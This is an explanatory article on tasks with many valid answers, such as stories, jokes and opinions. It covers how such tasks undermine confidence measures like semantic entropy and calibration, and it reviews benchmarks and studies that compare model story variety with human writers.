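# Fiction, jokes and opinions: tasks with many valid answers, and what they mean for measuring a language model's confidence

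## Why some tasks have many right answers

A language model, a program that produces text in reply to a request, might be asked to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper, tell a joke, say whether a city is right to cap rents, or name the capital of France. Only the question about France has a single correct answer. A good continuation of the story could bring in a storm or a letter from a lost brother, and a model that writes about the letter makes no mistake by leaving out the storm.

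The story, the joke and the question about rents are open-ended tasks, which several answers with different content can satisfy equally well. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", count as one. The usual test of a model's ability compares its reply with a stored correct answer, and a common test of reliability repeats a question and checks whether the replies agree. Both tests suit a question like "What is the capital of France?", but the lighthouse story has no stored correct answer, and the user may want ten different continuations.

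Many everyday requests fall between these extremes. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds by how verifiable the answer is and which differences between answers a user would find meaningful.

| Kind of request | Example | How two good answers may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Not at all |
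| Several correct answers | Any one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Which option |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Method of solution |
| Practical or design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Method of solution |
| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Which facts come to the fore |
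| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, genre, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | View or perspective |

Two solutions may use different methods to count the divisors of 196, but both must get nine. Two riddles that differ only in vocabulary are almost the same riddle. Jain and colleagues therefore warn that encouraging variety on every task could produce a model that misreports history, while neglecting variety could produce one that repeats the same story arc however often a user asks. Benchmarks such as Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests, cover only some of the tasks in the table.

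### Four reasons for more than one valid answer

A task can have many right answers because the request leaves most choices open. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) divides producing a reply into steps: a speaker interprets the request, decides what to convey, and then finds words for it. In translation, the source text largely fixes what to convey, so most of the freedom is in the wording. A story prompt fixes very little, so two writers who understand a prompt about a lighthouse keeper in the same way can still write very different stories.

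Another reason is that stories and jokes get part of their value from surprising the reader, so no fixed answer can stay the best one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the standard definition in psychology requires a creative product to be new and valuable, and the philosopher Margaret Boden adds that it must be surprising. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) cites a related claim by literary theorists from Keats to Umberto Eco, who regard gaps and openness to several readings as a condition of literary writing.

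Jokes are a simpler example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* describes the incongruity theory as the dominant theory of humour. On this theory, a set-up creates an expectation and the punch line violates it. A listener who already knows the punch line has less of an expectation to violate. According to *Play-mirth theory*, a psychological account of humour, a funny memory can cause laughter again for a while, but "humor wears out with repetition". One boy in *Teaching comprehension of double‐meaning jokes to young children* often rated repeated jokes as less funny, and told the experimenter, "I've already heard that one." He is only one child, but few readers will find his reaction strange. Even if a panel could identify the funniest joke in the world, a model that told it on every request would soon be tiresome.

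Success can also depend on the audience. A joke about double-entry bookkeeping may amuse an accountant but not a ten-year-old, and neither of them is wrong. In *Humor creation during efforts to find humorous cognitive reappraisals of threatening situations*, eight raters scored 477 humorous ideas from 0 (not funny at all) to 3 (extremely funny). The researchers chose a large panel because people vary so much in what amuses them. The raters' reliability was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, which suggests that taste in jokes varies a good deal but is not arbitrary.

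Finally, people disagree about values. Baan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether we should have guns at home, where the answers will vary with where people live and the society they grew up in. Two residents may accept all the available facts about rent caps and still weigh a tenant's security against an owner's freedom differently. Calling both answers "valid" is more contentious here than it is for stories, because someone who thinks rent caps unjust does not regard the opposite view as equally correct, while someone who enjoys one ending can accept that another is as good. An observer can still make the weaker claim that informed and reasonable people hold both views and that the request alone does not settle which of them a model should give.

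Open choices and surprise widen the range of things a model could write, while audience and values lead readers to disagree about what it wrote. Either can happen without the other. A model might write ten different stories that every reader likes, or the same story ten times while readers differ on whether it is good. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, separate the two mathematically by treating the wording of the request, the generation of the reply and the reader's interpretation as successive random steps. They ask analysts to state which of these steps they hold fixed and which they vary.

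### What still counts as a bad answer

A task with many valid answers can still have bad ones. If a prompt opens a story about a lighthouse, a continuation that describes a tax return instead does not fit the prompt. An argument for or against capping rents is bad if it relies on an invented figure for last year's increases.

Novelty alone does not make a reply good. Kant observed that "there can be original nonsense", and the psychologist Thomas Schultz used "nonsense" for an incongruity that a listener cannot resolve. There is some evidence that pointless jokes are also less surprising. In the brain-imaging study *To Resolve or Not To Resolve, that Is the Question*, participants found jokes whose oddity resolves into sense both more surprising and funnier than absurd ones, such as a joke in which margarine becomes a butterfly when someone throws it out of the window. Other theorists hold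 that resolution matters only to some humour, so a joke without a tidy resolution does not necessarily fail.

An answer is adequate if it satisfies the request under some reasonable reading, even if it isn't the best one available. Adequate answers can still differ in quality. Two openings can both continue the lighthouse story, but an editor may want to publish only one of them. A test that checks whether answers are adequate therefore measures something different from a test that ranks them.

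### Sampling, entropy and confidence

A language model can reply differently to the same request because its text is drawn partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature rescales the probabilities before the draw. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model, so a measurement of variety applies only to a model at a particular setting.

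Entropy puts a number on the spread. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times, and it replies "Paris" nine times and "Lyon" once. If we take these shares as estimates of the probabilities, the entropy is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322), or about 0.47 bits. Suppose the person then asks ten times for the opening of a story and gets ten different openings. Each has a share of 0.1 and contributes 0.332 bits, so the entropy is 3.32 bits, the highest value ten samples can give. All ten openings may be good. If the person asks ten times for the capital of a little-known province and gets ten different towns, the entropy is also 3.32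 bits, but at least nine of the answers are wrong.

Researchers often compute semantic entropy, which treats answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as one answer. This does not remove the problem. The ten story openings differ in meaning, so grouping answers by meaning does not lower their entropy.

A confidence score is any number meant to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines it for a single prediction as the probability that the prediction is correct. Calibration is how well such scores match how often the answers are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured both by sampling. They drew several replies to each question, used another model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and took the share of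 replies with the most common answer as the confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

The procedure gives a confidence of 0.9 for the capital of France, which is reasonable, and 0.1 for the story. It would be a serious mistake to read 0.1 as a one-in-ten chance of a good opening, and no one could check the calibration without first deciding what makes an opening right.

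Even on factual questions, the link between agreement and accuracy depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then shapes it to follow instructions and suit human preferences, often using a separate reward model trained to predict those preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They attribute this to the training objective. If a base model put 70% of its probability on one answer and that answer was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would improve the model's predictions, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies, has a different objective, and in their experiments it systematically broke the calibration. Asking for step-by-step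 reasoning also broke it.

Entropy requires someone to decide which answers count as the same, which is awkward for long texts. Embedding similarity avoids this decision by turning each text into a long list of numbers that represents its content, then using the angle between two lists to measure how similar the texts are. Researchers can also use a model judge, a general-purpose model asked to grade or compare answers. Jain and colleagues tested both methods against eleven annotators, who decided whether the two replies in each of 105 pairs differed in a way that a user would find meaningful. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with the majority verdict, while three model judges, given descriptions like those in the table above, reached between 0.90 and 0.94.

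That result somewhat overstates the judges' advantage, because much of their lead came from requests with checkable answers. On creative writing, embedding distance scored 0.79, higher than two of the three judges. The annotators also agreed with each other less often on creative writing than on any other kind of request. With only 15 pairs for each kind of request, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

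### Three sources of variation, and an older pair of terms

Since ten different replies can mean quite different things, it is natural to ask where the differences come from. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, who wrote matched versions of the same questions in order to compare the cases, distinguish three sources:

- **Knowledge uncertainty**: the question has one answer and the model does not know it. The model should decline to answer or look the answer up.
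- **Output variability**: several answers are valid, as when a user asks for an example of an animal that lives in the desert. Any of them will do, and the model can give one with confidence.
- **Input ambiguity**: the request can mean more than one thing. The model should ask which meaning the user has in mind.

Output variability lowers the probability of each answer. If a model is asked to name a desert animal and spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each has a probability of 1/N, which shrinks as N grows even if the model makes no mistakes about which animals live in deserts.

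Machine-learning researchers have traditionally divided uncertainty into two categories. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the data, so more data can't remove it. Mucsányi and colleagues classify every case of "more than one good answer" as aleatoric. One of their examples is a request for a crayon drawing of monsters with ice-cream-cone bodies, which many pictures would satisfy. In their terms, the true distribution of answers to such a request has an entropy above zero.

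The classification is consistent, but it fits language badly because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and a conversation can often reduce it. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a user asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. The answer depends on which country the user means, which a model can learn by asking a follow-up question but not from more training data. They cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, have similar ambiguities. Baan and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the definitions, which tie the source of uncertainty to whether anyone can reduce it. For example, variation among human writers usually counts as irreducible because it comes from the data, but clearer instructions to the writers would reduce it.

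The word "aleatoric", from the Latin for dice, also suggests noise, which is the wrong description of a choice between good stories. When a thermometer gives slightly different readings of the same temperature, averaging them gives a better estimate of the true value. The lighthouse story has no true continuation for ten versions to approximate, and averaging them would not produce a story worth reading. A user can narrow the choice by asking for a ghost story set in 1890, but that new request also has many good answers.

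The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty causes difficulties even outside language. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a learner whose data leave only two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads or that it always lands tails. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses would say it is at its maximum here, while those who define it by the number of remaining hypotheses would say it is close to zero. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

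Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction because they consider it often unclear and, for many practical purposes, irrelevant. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the terms because they think they still help during training, especially when developers choose which examples to label next, since labelling more examples is worthwhile only where the model lacks knowledge. They ask anyone who uses the terms to define them and say what the resulting estimate is for.

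## Factual questions with several right answers: how confidence scores go wrong

Some factual questions have several right answers that a researcher can list in full. "Name one component of the fire triangle" has three: heat, fuel and oxygen. A researcher can check every reply against the list, work out how often a model is right, and compare that with its confidence score. Researchers can therefore use such questions, unlike the lighthouse story, to test whether having several right answers is enough by itself to lower a confidence score.

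### How semantic entropy works

Many confidence scores start from agreement between samples, and semantic entropy is one of the best known. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed it because ordinary entropy treats a change of wording as a change of answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Fewer than 20 were often enough.
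2. Group the answers that share a meaning. Two answers go together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. A small model makes this judgement with the question in view, since "Paris" asserts nothing until it replies to "What is the capital of France?"
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three texts is 0.94, using natural logarithms. The first two answers entail each other, so they form one group with a probability of 0.9, and the semantic entropy is only 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", no answers would be grouped and the semantic entropy would also be 0.94.

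The method assumes that a model will give the same answer repeatedly if it has learned that answer, and different answers if it is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this can catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another random draw would have produced something else. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one draw and a wrong one on the next. The method does not catch errors that a model repeats, such as a common misconception in its training data.

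Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the score worked using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and ordinary entropy 0.691. That is a solid improvement, but it comes from trivia, science and arithmetic questions with reference answers, where disagreement between samples usually means that some are wrong.

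### Eighteen right answers out of twenty

In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that answers two questions about headaches 20 times each and is right 18 times on each. One question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol. All 18 right answers are "acetaminophen", so the confidence score, which is the share of samples that agree, is 0.9.

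The other question asks for an over-the-counter headache drug. Six of the right answers are "acetaminophen" and twelve are "ibuprofen". Wang and colleagues put the confidence at 0.3, the share of answers that are "acetaminophen". Ibuprofen, the more common answer, would get 0.6. Both figures are far below 0.9, although the model was right just as often as on the Tylenol question. Semantic entropy also makes the model look less confident here. If the two wrong answers name the same drug, it is 0.33 for the Tylenol question and 0.90 for this one.

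Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called MACE to measure the size of the effect. It has 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six right answers. Every question has the form "Name one X that satisfies Y". To add right answers, the researchers loosened the condition, for example by asking who won a prize over five years instead of in a single year. They took most of the facts from the database Wikidata, and experts then corrected errors and filled gaps in the answer lists.

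They tested 15 confidence scores on models from four families, all released in 2024. The table gives some of the results, as percentages, for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

| | 1 right answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, converted to a confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
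| Confidence the model states with its answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer against other candidates | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

When questions have one right answer, agreement is close to accuracy on average. When they have six, accuracy is 14 points higher and agreement is 15 points lower, so agreement understates accuracy by about 26 points. The two scores at the bottom of the table are no better as estimates, because they stay around 90% while the model gets between 48% and 62% of the questions right.

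Scores based on the probability of a single reply also fall. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that has learned both names must divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick" at the first word. On MACE, the entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 for questions with one right answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

The damage looks smaller if the scores are used only to rank answers from least to most likely to be correct. When Wang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.802 to 0.753, and that of semantic entropy from 0.789 to 0.725. They describe the methods as collapsing, which fits the gap between confidence and accuracy better than these drops in AUROC.

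### Why larger models lose more

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but by only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. It fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 3.6 points for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate between more of them. A small model that has learned only one winner of a prize will keep naming that person, so the agreement among its answers stays high. To check this explanation, they counted the groups of answers to which each model gave more than a minimal probability. Larger models had more of these groups, especially on questions with many right answers.

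The explanation is plausible, but this check is weaker than it looks. The count includes wrong answers as well as right ones, so it measures spread as well as knowledge. The researchers also report that models are less confident on questions where their answers form more groups, but for Llama-3.1-70B this correlation weakens from −0.39 on questions with one right answer to −0.06 on questions with six, where the explanation most depends on it.

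### Adding up confidence over several answers

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called Semantic Confidence Aggregation. If a model splits its probability between two good answers, they argue, its confidence should be the total for both and not the figure for the more common one. They sample 20 replies, group them by meaning, add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and then add up the groups that exceed a threshold τ:

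confidence = Σ P(C), over the groups C with P(C) > τ.

Setting τ to zero worked about as well as the best threshold. The score is then the sum of the probabilities of all 20 replies, so the replies don't need to be grouped. This sum reached an AUROC of 0.767 on the full mixture of questions, compared with 0.753 for agreement. The two were almost equal on questions with one right answer.

The gain may be small partly because the formula counts a reply every time it recurs. A reply with probability p turns up about 20p times in 20 samples and adds p to the total each time, so it contributes about 20p². A model that always gives one answer in the same words scores 20. A model that splits its probability equally between two right answers scores about 10, and one that splits it equally among six scores about 3.3. The total therefore still falls as the number of right answers grows, in the same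 proportion as agreement does.

The total can exceed 1, so it can't be read as the probability of being right and is useful only for ranking. Computing it also requires access to the model's probabilities, so Wang and colleagues report it only for the open Llama and Qwen models. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, the total scored 0.756, lower than plain agreement at 0.780. For one mid-sized Qwen model, asking the model whether its answer was true ranked the mixed questions better than the total did, scoring 0.770 against 0.738.

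Counting each distinct answer once would bring the total for two good drugs close to 1, as the repair is meant to do. But the total would also be close to 1 for a model that splits its answers between two useless drugs, because the sum doesn't depend on whether the answers are right.

### The same question in three versions

Loosening a question, as MACE does, adds right answers but also makes the question easier. *Why Don't You Know?*, which separates ignorance, valid variety and unclear requests, keeps the subject fixed and changes the question. Its researchers started with *MAQA* (2024), a collection by Yang, Yoo and Lee of questions with several right answers. They used GPT-5 to rewrite each question in three ways, and annotators corrected or rejected the rewrites.

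One version of each question has a single answer, such as which football club first won the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup (Juventus). Another accepts any item from a list, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A third is unclear because it leaves out something essential, such as asking which club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. The researchers used 539 such triplets to test 16 methods on five models.

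Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, describes how much a system would gain by withholding its most doubtful answers. The researchers rank the answers by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain ones first, and plot the quality of those that remain. They stop at 75%, since a system that withholds nearly everything is of little use. They then compare the area under this curve with the areas for random removal and for an oracle that removes the worst answers first:

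PRR = (area for the score − area for random removal) / (area for the oracle − area for random removal).

A ratio of 0 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it is as good as the oracle. If the three areas were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the ratio would be 0.5.

Averaged over the five models, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on questions with one answer to 0.429 on questions with several. The score for stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. To get stated confidence, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked how probable it was. Scores for the other 14 methods also fell.

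The models behind these averages differed greatly. Semantic entropy improved slightly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, from 0.611 to 0.640, but dropped from 0.743 to 0.237 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Four of the 16 methods improved on the small Llama model and seven on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while every method got worse on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. The researchers suggest, much as Wang and colleagues do, that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and so keeps returning it.

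Newer models have the same problem. On GPT-5.6, the performance of a score that counts the distinct meanings among the samples fell from 0.340 to −0.029, slightly worse than removing answers at random. The performance of stated confidence fell from 0.478 to 0.209.

The size of these drops is somewhat uncertain, for two reasons. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the single-answer questions and 44 on the others, so a few answers can shift its ratios considerably. The grading also counts any unlisted answer as wrong, so a large model would have lost marks for any correct answer missing from the list. Annotators checked that every listed answer fitted the question, but they were not instructed to check that the list was complete.

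The two studies also differ on whether it helps to ask the model about its own answer. In MACE, scores from a separate check of the answer were among the most stable, but in the triplets, stated confidence had the largest average drop of any method. The prompts, the questions and most of the models differed, so it would be unwise to assume that self-checking works in general.

### Unclear questions push the score the other way

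When a question is unclear, a model can look more confident than it should. If a user asks when "that building" went up, the model should ask which building. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 never asked for clarification on 539 unclear questions, and the highest rate among the five models tested was 3.5%. The models stuck to one reading of the question, so their samples agreed. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on clear questions they got wrong.

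The ratio for semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.444 when unclear questions were mixed in with the single-answer ones. A developer who relied on semantic entropy would tend to withhold good advice about headache drugs and let through a confidently stated date for an unknown building.

The clarification rates probably understate how often these models would ask a user what they meant. *Why Don't You Know?* describes the models as having no instructions about asking for clarification, but the prompt told them to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, which left little room for a question.

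### Why the spread of answers is not enough

More samples would not solve the problem. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that even knowing all of a model's answer probabilities isn't enough to tell whether the model doesn't know the answer or the question has several valid ones. By "ambiguity" they mean that a question has several valid answers, not that it is unclear.

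They compare the model's probabilities over distinct answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, which says how probable each right answer should be. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, is zero when only one answer is right. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p*ᵢ log(p*ᵢ / pᵢ). It measures how far the model's distribution p is from the true distribution p*, and a confidence score should track it.

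If only one answer is right, the divergence reduces to −log p(right answer), and entropy is a good guide to it. High entropy means no answer has much probability, so the right one can't have much either. Low entropy means one answer has most of the probability. That answer could be wrong, but a model with low average error can't often be confidently wrong. This explains why semantic entropy did well in its early tests.

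When a question has several right answers, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a model gives acetaminophen and ibuprofen a probability of 0.5 each. If the true distribution is also half and half, the divergence is zero. If only acetaminophen is right, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Any score computed only from the model's probabilities is the same in both cases, because those probabilities are the same. The proof extends this to any number of answers K. Whatever the model's probabilities are, the true distribution could match them exactly, or it could put all its probability on the answer with the lowest probability under the model, which makes the divergence at least log K.

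Combining several models does not help either. If three models each assign all their probability to a different component of the fire triangle, they disagree as much as possible, and researchers often treat disagreement between models as a sign of ignorance. Yet the models' average matches a true distribution that gives each component a third.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, which gave heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. They then measured how often a score correctly identifies which of two questions has the larger divergence, where 0.5 is chance. For the base version of Gemma-3-12B, semantic entropy scored 0.91 on single-answer trivia but 0.55 and 0.66 on two sets of questions with several answers. On questions with the most evenly spread answers, many scores were inversely related to the error, so a wide spread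 went with a smaller error.

This test sets an odd standard for a question that begins "Name one". A model that always replies "heat" is always right, yet it has a large divergence because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. The near-chance results therefore show that scores fail to track mismatches in frequency, which is not quite the same as failing to track wrong answers. The central argument also applies to wrong answers, because a model that alternates between two drugs may be right every time, half the time or never, with the same probabilities in all three cases.

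Semantic entropy again worked less well on larger Gemma models, with its score falling from 0.69 at 1 billion parameters to 0.52 at 27 billion on one set. Tomov and colleagues explain this differently from Wang and colleagues. In Tomov and colleagues' data, the larger models' answers varied less, not more. Small models often lacked the knowledge to answer and gave widely varying answers, so variation was still a sign of ignorance. Each explanation could hold for different models and questions, and neither study settles this.

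The proof covers only scores computed from the answer probabilities. It does not cover methods that also use the question, for example to estimate how many right answers it has, or methods that read the model's internal activity. However, the simple methods of the latter kind that Tomov and colleagues trained reached only 0.56 to 0.65 on the set where semantic entropy did worst.

### What does not carry over to stories and jokes

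All these studies depend on a list of right answers. In 2025, Wang and colleagues left out even factual requests such as naming a great scientist, because no one could list every right answer. AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio can be computed only after every reply has been judged. Scoring a model by the share of its replies that are adequate would treat acetaminophen and ibuprofen alike, but someone must first decide what makes a story adequate.

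Grouping by entailment also fails, because each new opening of a story forms its own group. Farquhar and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with biographies, where one sample might cover a person's family and the next their profession. They split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of the replies. This works because a real person has a particular birthplace, whereas the model can give the fictional lighthouse keeper a different birthplace in each version without making a mistake.

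Summing probabilities is no better for long texts. If each token of a 300-token story had a probability of 0.5, the whole story would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰, however good it was. Stories also have no equivalent of the Wikipedia counts that Tomov and colleagues used for the fire triangle. Even if someone counted how often published lighthouse stories contain a storm, a writer who left the storm out would not be making an error.

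## Story completion: comparing models with human writers

A story prompt has no list of right continuations, so researchers have compared models with people. If ten writers take the lighthouse prompt in ten directions, the prompt leaves a great deal open, and a model that has learned how people write should cover a similar range. The model should vary little when translating a sentence that ten translators render in nearly the same words. Researchers call the variation among people's responses "human production variability".

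Some of them call a model that matches this range "calibrated". The word has a different meaning here than it does for factual questions. It means that the model's stories vary as much as the human writers' stories do, and it doesn't give a probability that any particular story is good.

### Measuring the distance between stories

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, took several human texts and several model texts for the same input. They measured the distance between every pair of human texts and every pair of model texts, and compared the averages:

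excess variety = average distance between model texts − average distance between human texts.

Ten stories make 45 pairs. A positive result means that the model varied more than people did. The researchers used three distances, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Words**: the share of words in the two texts that have no match in the other. "The keeper slept" and "The ship sank" have only "the" in common, so four of their six words have no match and the distance is 0.67.
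- **Grammar**: the same calculation for pairs of neighbouring parts of speech. Both sentences consist of an article, a noun and a verb, so the distance is 0.
- **Meaning**: how far apart the embeddings of the two texts lie.

The story prompts came from WritingPrompts, a collection of premises and stories from a Reddit forum. The researchers used 759 prompts with at least five human stories each. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that they had trained further on stories from the same forum. It had not had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. They also tested other models of the period on translation, text simplification and dialogue. The table shows the excess variety for three of the four tasks.

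| Distance | Translation | Dialogue | Stories | Stories at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | −0.249 | +0.060 | −0.001 | −0.043 |
| Grammar | −0.152 | +0.041 | +0.069 | +0.137 |
| Meaning | −0.129 | +0.065 | +0.004 | −0.068 |

The translation model varied far less than human translators. Ten people translated "reacted cautiously" into German in six ways, while all ten of the model's samples used the same phrase. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the dialogue and story models "moderately overestimate the open-endedness" of the task.

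For stories, almost all the evidence for that conclusion comes from grammar. GPT-2's stories differed from each other in wording and meaning about as much as people's did. When the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.5, the stories differed less in meaning than human ones, so whether a model's stories vary more or less than people's depends on the temperature as well as the model.

The 2023 paper reports that GPT-2 produced too much variety, although a later study of the same kind, discussed below, describes the result as showing too little.

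### Why matching people is an imperfect standard

Two sets of measurements can have similar averages and still differ, so Giulianelli and colleagues also split the human stories for each prompt into two groups. They compared sets using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of measurements would have to shift to turn into another. For meaning, the distance was 0.051 between the two human groups and 0.079 for GPT-2, which is larger but fairly close.

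Some of the models' extra variety came from mistakes. In one dialogue, a speaker says they need to take a business call. All the human replies were short and agreeable, such as "Sure! Go ahead." The model's replies included "You don't need a business call. You need a friend." One story prompt asked every writer on the forum to use the same fictional world. The human stories were similar because the writers could read each other's work, but GPT-2 could not and wrote about unrelated worlds.

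The second example also shows a weakness in the human data. Forum users can read earlier replies before writing their own, which could make their stories more alike or more different. The researchers also stopped every generated text at 100 tokens, while the human stories averaged about 660 words, so the comparison of words and grammar is fair only if they cut the human stories to a similar length.

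How much a model's stories should vary depends on whether the model is meant to match a population or a single writer, because ten stories by ten people will usually differ more than ten stories by one person. Giulianelli and colleagues compared the model with a population, but they point out that the same method could compare it with a single writer.

### Ten human stories for each of 500 prompts

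Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They chose 500 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with ten human stories. Four models wrote ten stories for every prompt at each of five sampling settings, for a total of 100,000 stories.

In one of the paper's example prompts, the last person on Earth hears a knock. The human openings include a laugh at the universe's final joke and a voice calling "Pizza delivery". In each of the model openings, the survivor walks nervously to the door.

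For each prompt, the researchers computed the average distance between pairs of stories in meaning, words and grammar. These three numbers are the coordinates of a point, so the human stories produce 500 points, one per prompt. The researchers then found the convex hull of the points, which is the shape of a tight wrapping around them. They did the same for each model at each setting.

They call these shapes credal sets. In statistics, a credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone considers plausible, which is useful when the evidence does not single out one. The points here record how much the stories for a prompt varied, so they are not probability distributions.

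The researchers compare two shapes by looking at their corners:

overlap = ½ × (share of model corners near a human corner + share of human corners near a model corner).

"Near" means within a threshold that depends on how spread out the points are. If 8 of 20 model corners were near a human corner and 9 of 20 human corners were near a model corner, the overlap would be 0.425, where 1 is complete overlap.

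The paper's main result is a best score of 0.434, from Google's Gemma-2B at a temperature of 0.7. For several reasons, this score should not be read as 43% of human variety.

The paper defines the score as the overlap, but its results table lists 0.434 as "overall calibration" and has a separate column for overlap, where no model exceeds 0.033. The larger figure may also include the distance between the centres of the shapes and the ratio of their volumes, which are in the same table but not in the published formula.

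The corners also come from the most unusual prompts, so two sets of points could look alike for nearly all 500 prompts and still have different corners. The shapes don't show which point belongs to which prompt, so a model could vary widely where people agree and little where they differ, and still get a high score. The shapes also don't show what the stories were about. Ten model stories about tax returns could be as far apart as ten human stories about a lighthouse. A separate comparison, prompt by prompt, put the same Gemma setting closest to people, which gives some support to the ranking but doesn't explain what 0.434 means.

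Finally, the score shows that models differ from people, but not whether their stories vary too much or too little. The volumes of the shapes do not show this either, because a large volume means that the amount of variety changes a lot from prompt to prompt. A model could have a large volume if it wrote ten near-identical stories for one prompt and ten unrelated ones for another. On average, the shapes for the two post-trained models had 172% of the human volume, and those for the two base models had 49%.

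Garces Arias and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between base and post-trained models, or between small and large ones. They tested four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so they could have detected only a very large effect. The base models also came from different developers than the post-trained ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of post-training.

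### What the "epistemic" share measures

The paper also reports that between 39.4% and 72.0% of the models' uncertainty is epistemic, the traditional term for uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. The researchers calculate the share as

variance between sampling settings / (variance between settings + variance between prompts at one setting).

For Gemma-2B, the share is 0.233 / (0.233 + 0.091), or 72%. The share is high when the setting strongly affects how varied the stories are. The five settings were two temperatures and three rules for excluding unlikely tokens.

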